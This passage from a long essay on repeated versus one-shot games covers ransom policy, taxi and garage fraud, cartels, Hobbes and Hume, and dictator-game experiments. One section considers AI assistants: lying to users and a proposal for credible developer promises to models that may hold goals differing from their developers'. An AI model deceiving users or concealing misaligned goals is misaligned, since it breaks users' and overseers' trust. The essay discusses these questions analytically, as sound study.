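According to Galanter's figures, the United States government appealed to the Supreme Court only a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 per cent of its own appeals, hardly more than the two thirds that appellants win in general. But when its opponents appealed, it won 56 per cent of the time, although parties in that position usually win only about a third. The government had not chosen those cases, so its choice of cases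 is a poor explanation for this success. Better explanations are its expertise, the trust its lawyers had built up with the court, and the court's agreement with its legal views, but only the first two come from repeat play.

The pattern may not hold everywhere. Hendley, Ryterman and Murrell studied 328 Russian enterprises in *Do Repeat Players Behave Differently in Russia?* Repeat players there were generally less aggressive and less innovative than those Galanter described, though they often sued each other.

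### What one ransom payment is worth

A family whose relative has been kidnapped, or a firm whose files a gang has locked, is a clear example of a one-shotter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ransomware gang demands $300,000 from a firm. If the firm refuses, it will lose $1 million. If it pays, there is an 80 per cent chance that the gang restores everything and a 20 per cent chance that the firm loses the $1 million anyway. Paying costs $500,000 on average, half the cost of refusing, so the firm should pay.

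Now suppose that each payment leads to 0.6 further attacks on average, because it funds the gang and shows that extortion works. If the later victims refuse to pay, they lose $600,000 between them. This payment has saved one firm $500,000 and cost others more than that. If the later victims pay instead, each loses only $500,000, but each payment brings still more attacks. The total for the whole chain is then

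500,000 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 500,000/(1 − 0.6) = 1,250,000,

compared with $1 million if the first firm refuses and the gang gives up. Paying is the worse policy whenever each payment leads to more than 0.5 further attacks.

Whether a decision-maker should refuse depends on how many of those later attacks it would have to pay for. In the next table, the insurer covers the victim's whole loss.

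| Who decides | Share of later attacks they bear | Later loss from paying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, one of 1,000 possible victims | 1 in 1,000 | $600 | Pay |
| An insurer that covers a tenth of the firms | 1 in 10 | $60,000 | Pay |
| A government that counts every firm's losses | All | $600,000 | Refuse |

The insurer is a repeat player, but most later attacks hit its competitors' customers, so refusing would be cheaper only if the insurer covered more than five sixths of the market.

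The gang is a repeat player too. It has some reason to restore files, because victims will stop paying if word spreads that it doesn't. Many gangs now also steal data and charge for a promise to delete it, which is harder to enforce because the victim can't see whether the gang kept a copy. According to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026), a police operation against the LockBit gang found that criminals often keep the data after payment. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, takes the same view in the title of *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). If the chance that payment works falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the firm in the example saves only $100,000 by paying, and payment is a bad policy once it leads to more than 0.1 further attacks on average.

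### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

The example assumed a figure for later attacks, which researchers have tried to measure for kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, used a statistical model to find dates when the average rate of kidnapping shifted. They compared the United States and Britain, which say they make no concessions, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more from 1978 to 2013.

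The New America think tank's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reached a different conclusion. It covers 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Americans were the largest group, with 225, followed by Italians (148), French (143) and British (137). Policy did seem to affect what happened to hostages after capture. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans.

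Both studies have weaknesses. New America's totals don't account for how many citizens each country has in dangerous places, so the United States could top the list and still have lost fewer people than it would have if it had paid ransoms. Brandt and colleagues try to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but eight of their ten paying countries also belong to the European Union, so two of their three groups largely overlap. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, adds that al Qaeda's kidnappers in this period were often in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. If kidnappings of Europeans rose for that reason, ransom payments would have risen too and could be mistaken for the cause.

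A rough calculation shows that whether paying frees more people overall depends on which side of this disagreement is right. Suppose payment explains the whole difference between the American and European release rates. Refusing then leaves 75 of every 100 hostages unfreed, and paying leaves 19. By the same reasoning as in the ransomware example, paying frees more people overall unless each payment leads to more than about 0.75 further kidnappings. Brandt and colleagues estimate that concessions raised kidnappings by 72 per cent in the ten paying countries, where concessions ended about 24 per cent of cases. These figures imply about 1.8 further kidnappings per concession, while New America's comparison suggests a number near zero. The break-even point would be lower than 0.75 if jihadists killed Americans partly out of hatred for the United States, which Jenkins thinks likely, or if we counted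 the harm that terrorists do with the money.

There is some historical evidence for each side. In September 1969 Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador, and the government freed 15 prisoners to get him back. It freed 40 for the German ambassador the next June and 70 for the Swiss ambassador kidnapped that December. Uruguay refused to make concessions, but kidnappings there continued, partly because the kidnappers wanted publicity. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas turned to companies, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, and Jenkins thinks this was mainly because the governments destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally.

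A no-concessions policy can deter only kidnappers who know about it, believe it, and want what it denies them. Jenkins suspects the third condition fails most often. Kidnappers may want attention, a shield against air strikes, or money from a family that the policy doesn't bind.

The evidence on ransomware is thinner still. The CL0P gang probably made tens of millions of dollars from its first mass theft of data in 2021, when about a quarter of its victims paid, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). The gang has since used the same method four more times. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites estimates that only about 28 per cent of victims paid in 2025, a record low, yet the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by about half. Gangs may be attacking more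 firms to replace lost income, or attacks may have become cheaper to carry out.

### Keeping a promise not to pay

Britain plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published on December 3. Medium and large private organisations will still be able to pay, unless the payment would breach sanctions, but they will have to report attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that they must make a first report within 72 hours and another after 28 days. The new plan drops an earlier proposal that these victims notify officials before paying, so that officials could step in. A speech in Parliament carried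 by Westminster Brief noted that Australia already requires firms to report ransom payments.

A ban on paying changes the calculation in the table by taking the decision away from the firm, which would otherwise pay. It also gives a one-shotter a believable way to refuse, which Galanter thought one-shotters lacked. A hospital that could legally pay will find it hard to convince a gang that it won't, and a ban improves its chances.

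But the ban can deter gangs only if they know who it covers. The government will tell organisations if it counts them as critical infrastructure, but it won't publish the full list, for security reasons. A spokesperson did not answer when The Record, a news site, asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Many attacks are also opportunistic, so the gang may not think about the victim's legal position until it has locked the files.

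A promise not to pay is hardest to keep after an attack, because it has already failed to prevent one. Paying saves a known victim $500,000 at once, while refusing protects future victims who can't yet be identified. In the example, the government comes out only $100,000 ahead by refusing. If it could pay in secret, and the chance of other gangs finding out were below five in six, paying would be cheaper even for the government.

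Governments have given in to this temptation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get American hostages out of Lebanon. Some came home, but the kidnappers took others. Jenkins compares this to keeping a bank account of hostages to trade. In 2010 France resolved to pay fewer ransoms, but it paid ISIS in 2014. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* reported in 2025 that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, planned "national security exemptions" to the British ban. Exemptions would spare the country the worst losses, but gangs would then have most to gain from attacking whoever is most likely to get one.

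Firms probably break their own rules as well. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity* (2026), a minister said that 52 per cent of British businesses have a rule or policy against paying ransoms. Yet a survey by the security company Proofpoint, reported by SC Media, found that 58 per cent of British organisations that faced extortion paid. If the two samples were comparable, at least one victim in ten paid despite having a rule against it. The minister warned that nobody has an authoritative figure for payments, because many victims don't report them.

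### An AI assistant with millions of users

An AI assistant talks with an enormous number of people, many of them only once. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to have, and it says Claude should avoid even white lies. One reason is that talking with so many people puts Claude in an "unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can badly damage trust in later ones.

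Having many partners doesn't make a game repeated if no news passes between them, as with the rotating opponents in Nash's proposed experiment. Suppose a user asks an assistant about a poem and gets false praise. If the user never finds out and nobody else sees the conversation, the lie can't affect what anyone does later.

News of a lie can still spread, because users publish conversations, and journalists and researchers can put the same question to the AI assistant. A lie to one user is also good evidence of what the assistant tells others, since the same model answers everyone. When a shop clerk lies, customers learn little about the staff at other branches.

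Suppose, with invented figures, that any one white lie has a one in a million chance of becoming public, and that the assistant tells ten million of them. We should expect about ten to come out, and the chance that none does is about one in 22,000. The assistant's habit of lying is therefore almost certain to be discovered, even though any single lie is almost certain to stay hidden. If exposure would lose the assistant the trust of 100 million users, the expected loss from a single lie is the trust of 100 users. That expected loss is smaller once similar lies are already public.

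The argument is weaker for lies that nobody could ever check. It also assumes that the assistant cares about later conversations. The loss of trust affects Anthropic and future users, not the conversation in which the lie occurred, much as a bad settlement costs the insurer and not the employee who agreed to it. Training would therefore have to make the assistant give weight to that loss. Askell and Carlsmith don't rely on this argument alone. They also say that honesty is central to human ethics and that people will need to be able to trust increasingly capable AI systems.

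Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". This argument applies even if news of one response never reaches the other users. In one example, users ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of them are curious or worried about safety, and the answer gives the few who mean harm little help, so Claude should probably answer. The text says Claude should refuse some other requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt people.

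Suppose one sender in 1,000 means harm, and helping him does 500 times as much damage as an ordinary sender gains. Answering is the better policy, because the gains outweigh the damage by 999 to 500. If the damage were 5,000 times as great, refusing would be better. This holds even if the senders never hear of one another. Each exchange can be a one-shot game, but the assistant still has to choose one answer for all of them, as a government does when it sets a rule on ransoms.

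### Promises that an AI system could believe

The positions are reversed when a developer wants a model to believe a promise, such as a promise to compensate it for revealing that its goals differ from the developer's. The developer deals with many models over the years, while a particular model may receive such an offer only once. The model has little reason to trust the offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that developers routinely put models in fictional situations to test them, that they control most of what a model sees, and that no law prevents anyone from defrauding an AI system.

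The draft, which Forethought calls a rough research note, proposes that a company reserve a pair of markers, called honesty tags, for statements it guarantees to be true. The company would use the tags rarely, filter them out of users' messages, and train its models to recognise them. It would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The company could still deceive models in ordinary tests, but it would not make false offers of cooperation to a model that didn't know about the policy, except when testing models that have to withstand any input.

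The log would do for models what a shared record does for traders who never meet the same partner twice. Once a model has helped, the developer gains nothing more from that model by keeping its promise. The developer's reason to keep the promise is that later models may learn what happened to earlier ones.

The weakness is that the developer also controls the record, like an eBay seller who writes his own ratings. To address this, Forethought recommends that the developer include internal discussions of the policy in its training data and leave in examples of its own violations. It thinks advanced models may be able to tell real discussions from invented ones, or may doubt that a company would go to the trouble of faking them. If models still don't believe the record, they will treat a developer that keeps its promises no better than one that breaks them.

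## When the single-encounter model is correct

Some encounters stand alone, so their own payoffs give the right incentives. Adding an imaginary future to them is as much a mistake as leaving out a real one. For the two traders, the one-shot model is right whenever a trader gains more by cheating today than they can lose later. That can happen because they are unlikely to deal again, nobody who matters will find out, the victim won't be able to respond, or today's deal is worth more than all the later ones together.

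### No later meeting and no observer who matters

By the earlier test, later meetings matter only if the trader expects at least g more deals with this partner, which is one deal at the usual payoffs. A taxi driver who picks up a tourist in Athens expects far fewer. About 14,000 taxis work in the city (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*), so a visitor who takes ten more rides has roughly one chance in 1,400 of meeting the same driver again.

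Other people may still respond in the partner's place. To check, the trader should try to name someone who will learn what he did, know that he did it, and treat him differently as a result. An observer who can't act on what he sees makes no difference. Until 1998, restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles County had little power to act on what they saw, as Jin and Leslie explain in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*. They scored every kitchen out of 100 but could not impose fines, and customers hardly ever saw the scores. A restaurant risked closure only in extreme cases, such as an infestation or two consecutive scores below 60, and could reopen once it had fixed the problem.

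In January 1998 the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. The average inspection score rose from 76.8 to 89.6 after the change. Inspectors may have become more lenient once a grade could hurt a business, but many kitchens probably did become cleaner, since an earlier study by Jin and Leslie found that the grade cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent.

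Online reviews have given many passing customers a similar power. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) found that ratings help customers identify repairers who do the right work at a reasonable price, especially on sites that filter out untrustworthy reviews. A repairer who considers only whether a customer will return may therefore overlook the people who will read that customer's review.

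### An act that leaves the other side unable to respond

If an act destroys or disarms the other side, the number of meetings that would otherwise have followed no longer matters. The test is how certain it is that the victim can no longer respond, whether directly or through allies, courts or heirs.

In 149 BC, Rome wrongly treated its dealings with Carthage as a single encounter. According to the ancient historian Appian, Carthage surrendered 300 hostages and then its weapons, believing that obedience would save the city. The Roman consuls then ordered the inhabitants to leave and settle about ten miles from the sea. The consuls had little reason to fear a disarmed city, but the Carthaginians shut the gates, made new weapons and held out until 146 BC. Rome then destroyed Carthage, which could no longer retaliate, but other states had seen what happened. The Greek historian Polybius, who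 was at the siege, records that Greeks argued over whether Rome had acted treacherously.

Holt and Roth note that many military, legal and political conflicts are unique to their time and place, so nobody can predict the other side's choice from similar cases. Each side has to guess what the other is thinking, and its guess is likely to be imprecise. The one-shot model can therefore be correct for such a conflict and still give poor forecasts.

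### One deal larger than all the rest

Suppose the traders receive an order m times the usual size. Cheating an honest partner on it gains 45m. The deals after it are of the usual size, so the cheat still loses 45 in each of them, and he can expect δ/(1 − δ) of those. Cheating pays once

m > δ/(1 − δ).

The limit is 4 when δ is 0.8, 9 when δ is 0.9 and 99 when δ is 0.99. For other payoffs, these values are divided by g. Years of honest small deals are therefore weak evidence about how a partner will treat an order ten times as large. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) warned that an internet seller could quickly build a reputation in order to exploit it. The useful comparison is between the size of this deal and all the business the other person still expects from you.

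Traders who anticipate the problem could avoid it by sending a tenfold order through the agent described earlier. Each would then earn 600 instead of 750, but they could go on dealing honestly afterwards.

The traders could also split the order, as long as they open each parcel before sending the next. With δ at 0.9, the last parcel can be up to 9 times the usual size. The one before it can be up to 18 times, because a trader who cheated on it would lose the last parcel as well as his later business. By the same reasoning, the one before that can be up to 36 times. Three parcels sent in quick succession can therefore cover an order up to 63 times the usual size, provided the largest goes first.

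A cartel has a similar problem when demand is high. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) studies firms that know the state of demand before they set their prices. A firm's gain from undercutting the others depends on current demand, while the profits it later loses as punishment depend on future demand. In the model, each period's demand is independent of the last, so a boom raises the gain from undercutting but leaves the punishment unchanged.

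Suppose, with invented figures, that the monopoly price would bring each of two firms 50 in a normal year and 150 in a boom. Each kind of year is equally likely, and δ is 0.55. A firm that undercuts its rival in a boom gains 150 but gives up later profits worth about 122, so the monopoly price can hold in a normal year but not in a boom. The firms do best to cut the boom price until each earns about 79, when the gain from undercutting equals the later loss. If a boom means three times as many customers, they have to charge less in it than in a normal year. The firms lower the boom price to prevent undercutting, and neither undercuts in this equilibrium.

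Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their theory in the price wars of American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which they say happened when demand was high. They also found that cement prices moved against the business cycle, although output moved with it. Green and Porter's model, in which weak demand sets off a price war, draws on the same railways. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* points out that the two theories are compatible. Firms can observe demand directly in Rotemberg and Saloner's model but not in Green and Porter's.

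Real booms and recessions also tend to persist, so current demand helps predict future demand. Haltiwanger and Harrington allow for this in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*. In their model, the gain from undercutting is still greatest in booms, but collusion is hardest in recessions, when firms would lose relatively little from a price war. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* similarly finds that the highest prices a cartel can sustain may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and fall if it tends to reverse.

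The traders should therefore compare today's deal with the deals they expect next, not with past ones. If an order ten times the usual size will be followed by others just as large, the critical δ is still 0.5. If a trader expects his partner's business to shrink to less than a ninth of its present size, he gains by cheating on an ordinary deal even at a δ of 0.9.

### Partners who are replaced

Two firms can deal with each other for decades while their employees come and go. Suppose that before each deal there is a chance s that the trader's partner is replaced by a newcomer who knows nothing of past deals. The newcomer starts by trusting the trader, so a trader who has cheated loses 45 per deal only until the newcomer arrives. The chance of another deal with the partner he cheated is δ(1 − s), and this effective δ replaces δ in the calculation. In each row of the table, δ is 0.9.

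| Chance that a newcomer takes over before the next deal | Effective δ | Largest deal on which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 9 times the usual size |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| 40% | 0.54 | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.8 times |

In all four cases the trader expects nine more deals with the firm, but in the last he can expect fewer than one with the person he cheated, so cheating is too tempting even on an ordinary deal. Rotemberg and Saloner use a lower δ in their examples for a similar reason, since permanent punishment is less convincing if the members of an industry change. If the departing employee hands the newcomer a file on the trader, and the newcomer reads it and acts on it, δ returns to 0.9.

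### How sellers treat customers who won't be back

If sellers reasoned this way, they would treat passing strangers worse than regular customers. Economists have tested this mainly in markets for credence goods, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, and the customer may never learn whether he got it. Car repair is the standard example.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes Henry Schneider's experiment, which involved 91 undercover visits to garages. The car had a loose battery cable, too little coolant and a missing tail-light. On some visits the driver had moving boxes in the back and said he was leaving the area. On others he gave a nearby home address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic.

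Mechanics did poorly whether they thought the customer was a regular or was moving away. They recommended completely unnecessary repairs in about 30 per cent of visits and missed at least one of the planted defects in about 80 per cent. The prospect of repeat business made no noticeable difference to the diagnosis, the recommended repairs or their price. It affected only the diagnosis fee, which averaged $37.70 for the supposed regular and $59.75 for the man who was moving away.

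A motorist can compare that fee with another garage's but can't easily tell whether a repair was necessary. A mechanic who hopes to see him again therefore has a reason to keep the fee low but much less reason to recommend the right work. Incompetence may also explain part of the result, since a mechanic who can't find a fault won't find it for a regular customer either.

Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used tests in which Germany's main automobile club sent cars with five planted faults to garages. They assumed that garages within 1,500 metres of a motorway had more one-time customers, because breakdown trucks usually tow cars to the nearest garage. Only 6 of 134 garages charged for work they had not done. Three were among the 38 near a motorway and three among the other 96, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer when they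 controlled for competition, finances and competence, but they acknowledge that it rests on six cases.

The prospect of repeat business influences sellers more when customers can see the result. In California's mandatory vehicle emission inspections, motorists know at once whether their cars have passed. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that motorists were 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This gives inspectors a reason not to invent faults, but it may also tempt them to pass dirty cars, because the people who breathe the exhaust aren't their customers. *The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (List, 2005) found that sports-card dealers who expected to deal with a buyer again supplied better cards only when a third party could certify the quality.

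Restaurants in Los Angeles provide evidence on shared reputations. Before restaurants had to display hygiene grades, chain branches scored about 4 points higher on inspections than similar independent restaurants in the same area. A customer who falls ill at one branch may avoid the whole chain, so the chain has repeat customers even where each branch serves mostly strangers. The owner of a franchised branch bears only part of the loss when customers stay away. Burger King's franchised branches scored 4.9 points below its company-run ones, and the gap shrank to 0.1 points once every branch had to show its own grade.

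Jin and Leslie had more trouble showing that local regulars kept independent restaurants clean. Scores were lower in areas with many recreation jobs, as we would expect if tourists make restaurants careless, but higher in areas with many hotel jobs, which also indicate tourism. They reasoned that grade cards inform customers equally well everywhere, so if areas had differed only in costs or tastes, the cards would have raised scores without changing which areas were cleanest. The ranking changed a great deal, which suggests that customers in some areas had previously been better able to learn about hygiene, though it doesn't show whether they did so through repeat visits, neighbours or local news.

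The best-known study of taxi fraud against visitors suggests that it depends on what passengers seem to know, although people often cite such fraud as an example of what happens without repeat custom. In the final version of this Athens experiment, which Kerschbamer and Sutter also describe, undercover passengers took 348 rides with hidden GPS recorders. They travelled in groups of three, one after another, to the same destination. One passenger behaved like a local, another said in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. Drivers took the two who didn't know the city on longer detours. They also overcharged 23 per cent of the English speakers and 6 per cent of the Greek speakers. Overcharging added about 3 euros to the fare.

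The apparent locals were no more likely to meet the same driver again than the foreigners were. Balafoutas (2013), in *Don't get taken for a ride*, attributes the difference to what passengers knew. Greek fares follow the same rules nationwide, so a Greek speaker might spot a false surcharge and object before paying. The experiment can't rule out that drivers also felt freer to cheat foreigners. In a later experiment with 400 rides, passengers who said their employer would reimburse them were about 17 per cent more likely to pay too much, probably because drivers expected them not to care. Drivers were thus restrained mainly by the reaction they expected during the ride, which belongs in the payoffs of the single encounter.

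Drivers keep every extra euro they collect, but 77 per cent of the foreigners still paid the correct fare. The one-shot model describes these drivers' incentives correctly but does not predict what most of them did.

### The Foole and the sensible knave

Long before game theory existed, philosophers argued about when a person could safely break a promise. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes considers the case where the other party has already kept his side of the bargain. A trader would be in this position if he could open his partner's parcel and find the promised goods before packing his own.

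Hobbes replies that an act likely to ruin a man doesn't become reasonable because it happens to turn out well. He adds that nobody can survive without allies, and that a man who says it is reasonable to deceive those who help him can remain in a group only if its members misjudge him, which he can't sensibly rely on.

Hobbes's reply to the Foole works best against someone who declares his view. A Foole who says nothing and breaks one promise in secret gives his allies no reason to expel him. Hobbes can still answer that the Foole is not justified in feeling sure of secrecy, but the dispute is then about the odds of discovery, which may sometimes favour the Foole.

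Hobbes also discusses the largest stake he can think of, seizing a kingdom by rebellion. A successful rebel would gain enormously, and nobody would have the power to punish him. Hobbes answers that a rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed, and that one who does succeed teaches others to do the same to him.

David Hume returned to the problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" accepts honesty as a good general rule and follows it, but "takes advantage of all the exceptions". The knave is harder to answer than the Foole because he keeps his promises whenever others might notice. Hume admits that he may have no argument that would satisfy him, and says that honest people value their peace of mind and integrity more than the knave's gains.

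He adds that knaves often fail by their own standards. They intend to cheat in moderation and in secret, but then give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation and all future trust. The knave's policy therefore depends on how well he can recognise a safe exception.

### How sure a knave has to be

Suppose a trader with a δ of 0.9 believes he has found a deal in which his partner will never detect cheating. Cheating gains him 45 today, but if he is wrong, he also loses an expected 405 in later deals, a net loss of 360. One such mistake cancels the gains from cheating undetected eight times, so cheating is profitable on average only if he is wrong less than one time in nine.

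Even a good judge of people can be wrong about most of the exceptions he picks if safe ones are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one deal in 20 is safe, and that the trader recognises 90 per cent of the safe deals but mistakes 10 per cent of the others for safe ones. In 200 deals he will correctly pick 9 of the 10 safe ones and wrongly pick 19 of the 190 unsafe ones, so 19 of the 28 deals he thinks are safe, or about two thirds, are not. To profit from his exceptions, he would have to mistake fewer than about one unsafe deal in 170 for a safe one.

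Suppose cheating would stay hidden in 19 deals out of 20, and a trader can judge whether it would with 90% accuracy. His judgement then works well. Out of 200 deals, he would pick 171 where cheating is safe and only one where it is not. A taxi driver in Athens who will almost certainly never see his passenger again is in roughly this position. Before trusting his impression of a particular case, a trader should therefore ask how often cheating stays hidden in dealings of that kind.

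It is hard to measure how often people misjudge this outside the laboratory, because exceptions that stay secret leave no record, while failures may become public. The nearest laboratory equivalent is the end-timing described earlier, which cannot benefit players on average.

Undercover investigations show that a business can mistake an encounter for a one-shot game when its conduct will later become public. Six German garages charged for work they hadn't done in what seemed to be a routine inspection, but the customer was working with an automobile club that publishes each garage's results in its magazine and online. In Los Angeles, restaurants could keep dirty kitchens for years without customers knowing, until a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage on November 17, 1997. Inspectors began issuing grade cards 60 days later.

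## Why people cooperate with strangers they will not meet again

Most taxi drivers in Athens charged foreign passengers the correct fare, although they would almost certainly never see them again. A driver might still fear an argument at the end of the ride. Experimenters can remove most worries of this kind by pairing people for a single game in which neither learns who the other is. A player who cares only about his own earnings should then take whatever he can, but many people take less.

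### How much people give up

In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger who has no say. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled more than a hundred such experiments. About 64 per cent of people gave something. The average gift was 28 per cent of the money, counting those who gave nothing, so people who gave something gave about 44 per cent on average.

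Some of this generosity depends on how the experimenter sets up the choice. People give less when they could also take money from the stranger. Engel's analysis had found no significant effect of adding this option, but FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann re-examined the analysis in 2014 and found a large effect. They found the analysis otherwise robust.

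In an ultimatum game, the stranger can accept the share he is offered or reject it and leave both players with nothing. Hessel Oosterbeek and two co-authors found in a 2004 review that people offered 40 per cent of the money on average and that strangers rejected 16 per cent of offers. A selfish person might make a generous offer because he fears rejection, but he would never reject an offer himself, since any amount is better than nothing.

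Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma vary so much between studies that an average means little. David Sally's 1995 review of 37 studies, which covered both one-shot and repeated games, found rates from 5 to 97 per cent, with an average of 47. Students in Dal Bó's experiment cooperated 9 per cent of the time in one-shot games once they had some practice.

In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) compared 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants to find out which payoffs explain the variation in cooperation. She distinguished risk, the loss from being the only one to cooperate, from temptation, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. Risk best explained the differences between one-shot games, while temptation best explained those between repeated games of known length. Mengel adds in an LSE post that the effects did not weaken as people gained experience.

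*Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) found the opposite. It varied these payoffs independently in one-shot games and found that temptation mattered most, partly because it made people expect less cooperation from the other player. Risk had no significant effect. Changing one payoff at a time isolates its effect better than comparing studies that differ in many respects, but this was a single experiment, while the opposite result came from 96 studies. Both results count against the assumption that people want only money, because a selfish player would defect however small the risk and temptation were.

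### Habits from repeated life

The economist Ken Binmore thinks that neither biology nor culture has prepared people for one-shot games. *Social Norms* (Grose and Paternotte, 2013) explains that he treats ordinary life as an indefinitely repeated game with many equilibria. People learn from social norms which equilibrium to expect. When they meet an unfamiliar game in a laboratory, they act as they would in the everyday situation it most resembles. In one experiment, participants recognised the game as *harambee*, a Kenyan custom of collecting contributions for community projects, and played accordingly.

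Binmore and his colleagues at the University of Michigan created such habits in the laboratory. Two players each demanded a share of some money and received it only if their demands were compatible. Each group first played ten practice rounds against computer programs that settled on a particular division, then thirty rounds against one another. Different groups ended at different equilibria. When the researchers later asked what would be fair, people tended to name the division their own group had reached.

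If habits explain cooperation, it should decline as people learn what pays, as it did among Dal Bó's students. But Andreoni and Miller's Strangers cooperated at a steady rate for 200 rounds. Binmore replies that some habits fade very slowly. He and his colleagues simulated learning in an ultimatum game over $40, starting from a custom in which the proposer kept only $7. The simulated players took about 6,000 rounds to move significantly away from that custom, whereas experimenters often treat ten rounds as ample practice. Real people may learn faster, so we can conclude only that ten rounds of unchanged behaviour are weak evidence of a lasting preference.

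Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich objected in 2003 to the idea that people misapply old responses, because people readily distinguish single encounters from repeated ones, as Dal Bó's students did. Hagen and Hammerstein are more sympathetic to the idea in *Game theory and human evolution*. They conclude that the experiments show the limits of the models of the mind that economists and biologists usually assume. The ability to tell the two kinds of game apart doesn't rule out habit, since someone can know that a game will be played only once and still have feelings about cheating that he acquired elsewhere.

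### Cooperating in case you meet again

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, trace the generosity to natural selection. Our ancestors could rarely be certain that they would never meet someone again. Cheating a person who turned out to be a neighbour could lose them years of mutual help, far more than they lost by cooperating once with a person who then disappeared. In a later letter, two of the co-authors give the example of a traveller who refuses to share an airport taxi with a man who interviews him for a job the next day.

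The researchers tested the argument with a computer simulation. Each generation contained 500 agents, which the program paired at random for either a single prisoner's dilemma or a repeated one. Each agent received a clue about which kind of game it faced, but the clue was sometimes misleading. Agents that cooperated played tit-for-tat, and the others defected in every round. Agents that earned more had more offspring, and the simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

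In the first set of simulations, every agent used its clue and the known frequency of each kind of game to work out which kind it was more likely to be playing. Evolution could change the chance that an agent would cooperate after concluding that the game was one-shot. The researchers started this chance near zero, in line with the standard advice not to cooperate in a one-shot game.

In their main example, half of the games were single events, and cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. An agent that judged its game to be a single event was wrong 16 per cent of the time. Suppose that a repeated game lasted ten rounds on average and that the partner was ready to cooperate. Defecting then left the agent 1 better off if it was right and 17 worse off if it was wrong, because it earned 3 instead of 20. Over 100 games that agents judged to be single events, defecting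 would gain 84 and lose 272.

Agents in this setting evolved to cooperate in 96 per cent of the games they judged to be one-shot, and in 87 per cent when repeated games averaged five rounds. With clearer clues, agents misjudged games only 7 per cent of the time, but they still cooperated in 47 per cent of the games they judged to be one-shot when repeated games averaged ten rounds.

In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their judgement, but the evidence they required before treating a game as a single event could evolve. They came to require very strong evidence, and so cooperated in about 60 per cent of games that really were single events and defected in only 1 per cent of the repeated ones.

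The agents faced the same calculation as Hume's knave, who also has to ask how often he is wrong. *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile* (Zimmermann and Efferson, 2017) points out that an unbiased and rational player would behave as the agents did.

That makes it harder to explain the laboratory results this way. With the payoffs in the example, an agent should defect once it is more than about 94 per cent sure that the game is one-shot, and experimenters tell people outright that it is. The explanation works only if people doubt what they are told, or have generous impulses that don't fully respond to it. Delton and colleagues suggest that verbal assurances may compete with other cues, such as signs that the other participants belong to one's own community.

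### Why repetition need not produce generosity

Habit and natural selection can explain generosity towards strangers only if repeated dealings usually lead to cooperation. By the folk theorem, repeated dealings can just as well lead to exploitation or constant cheating.

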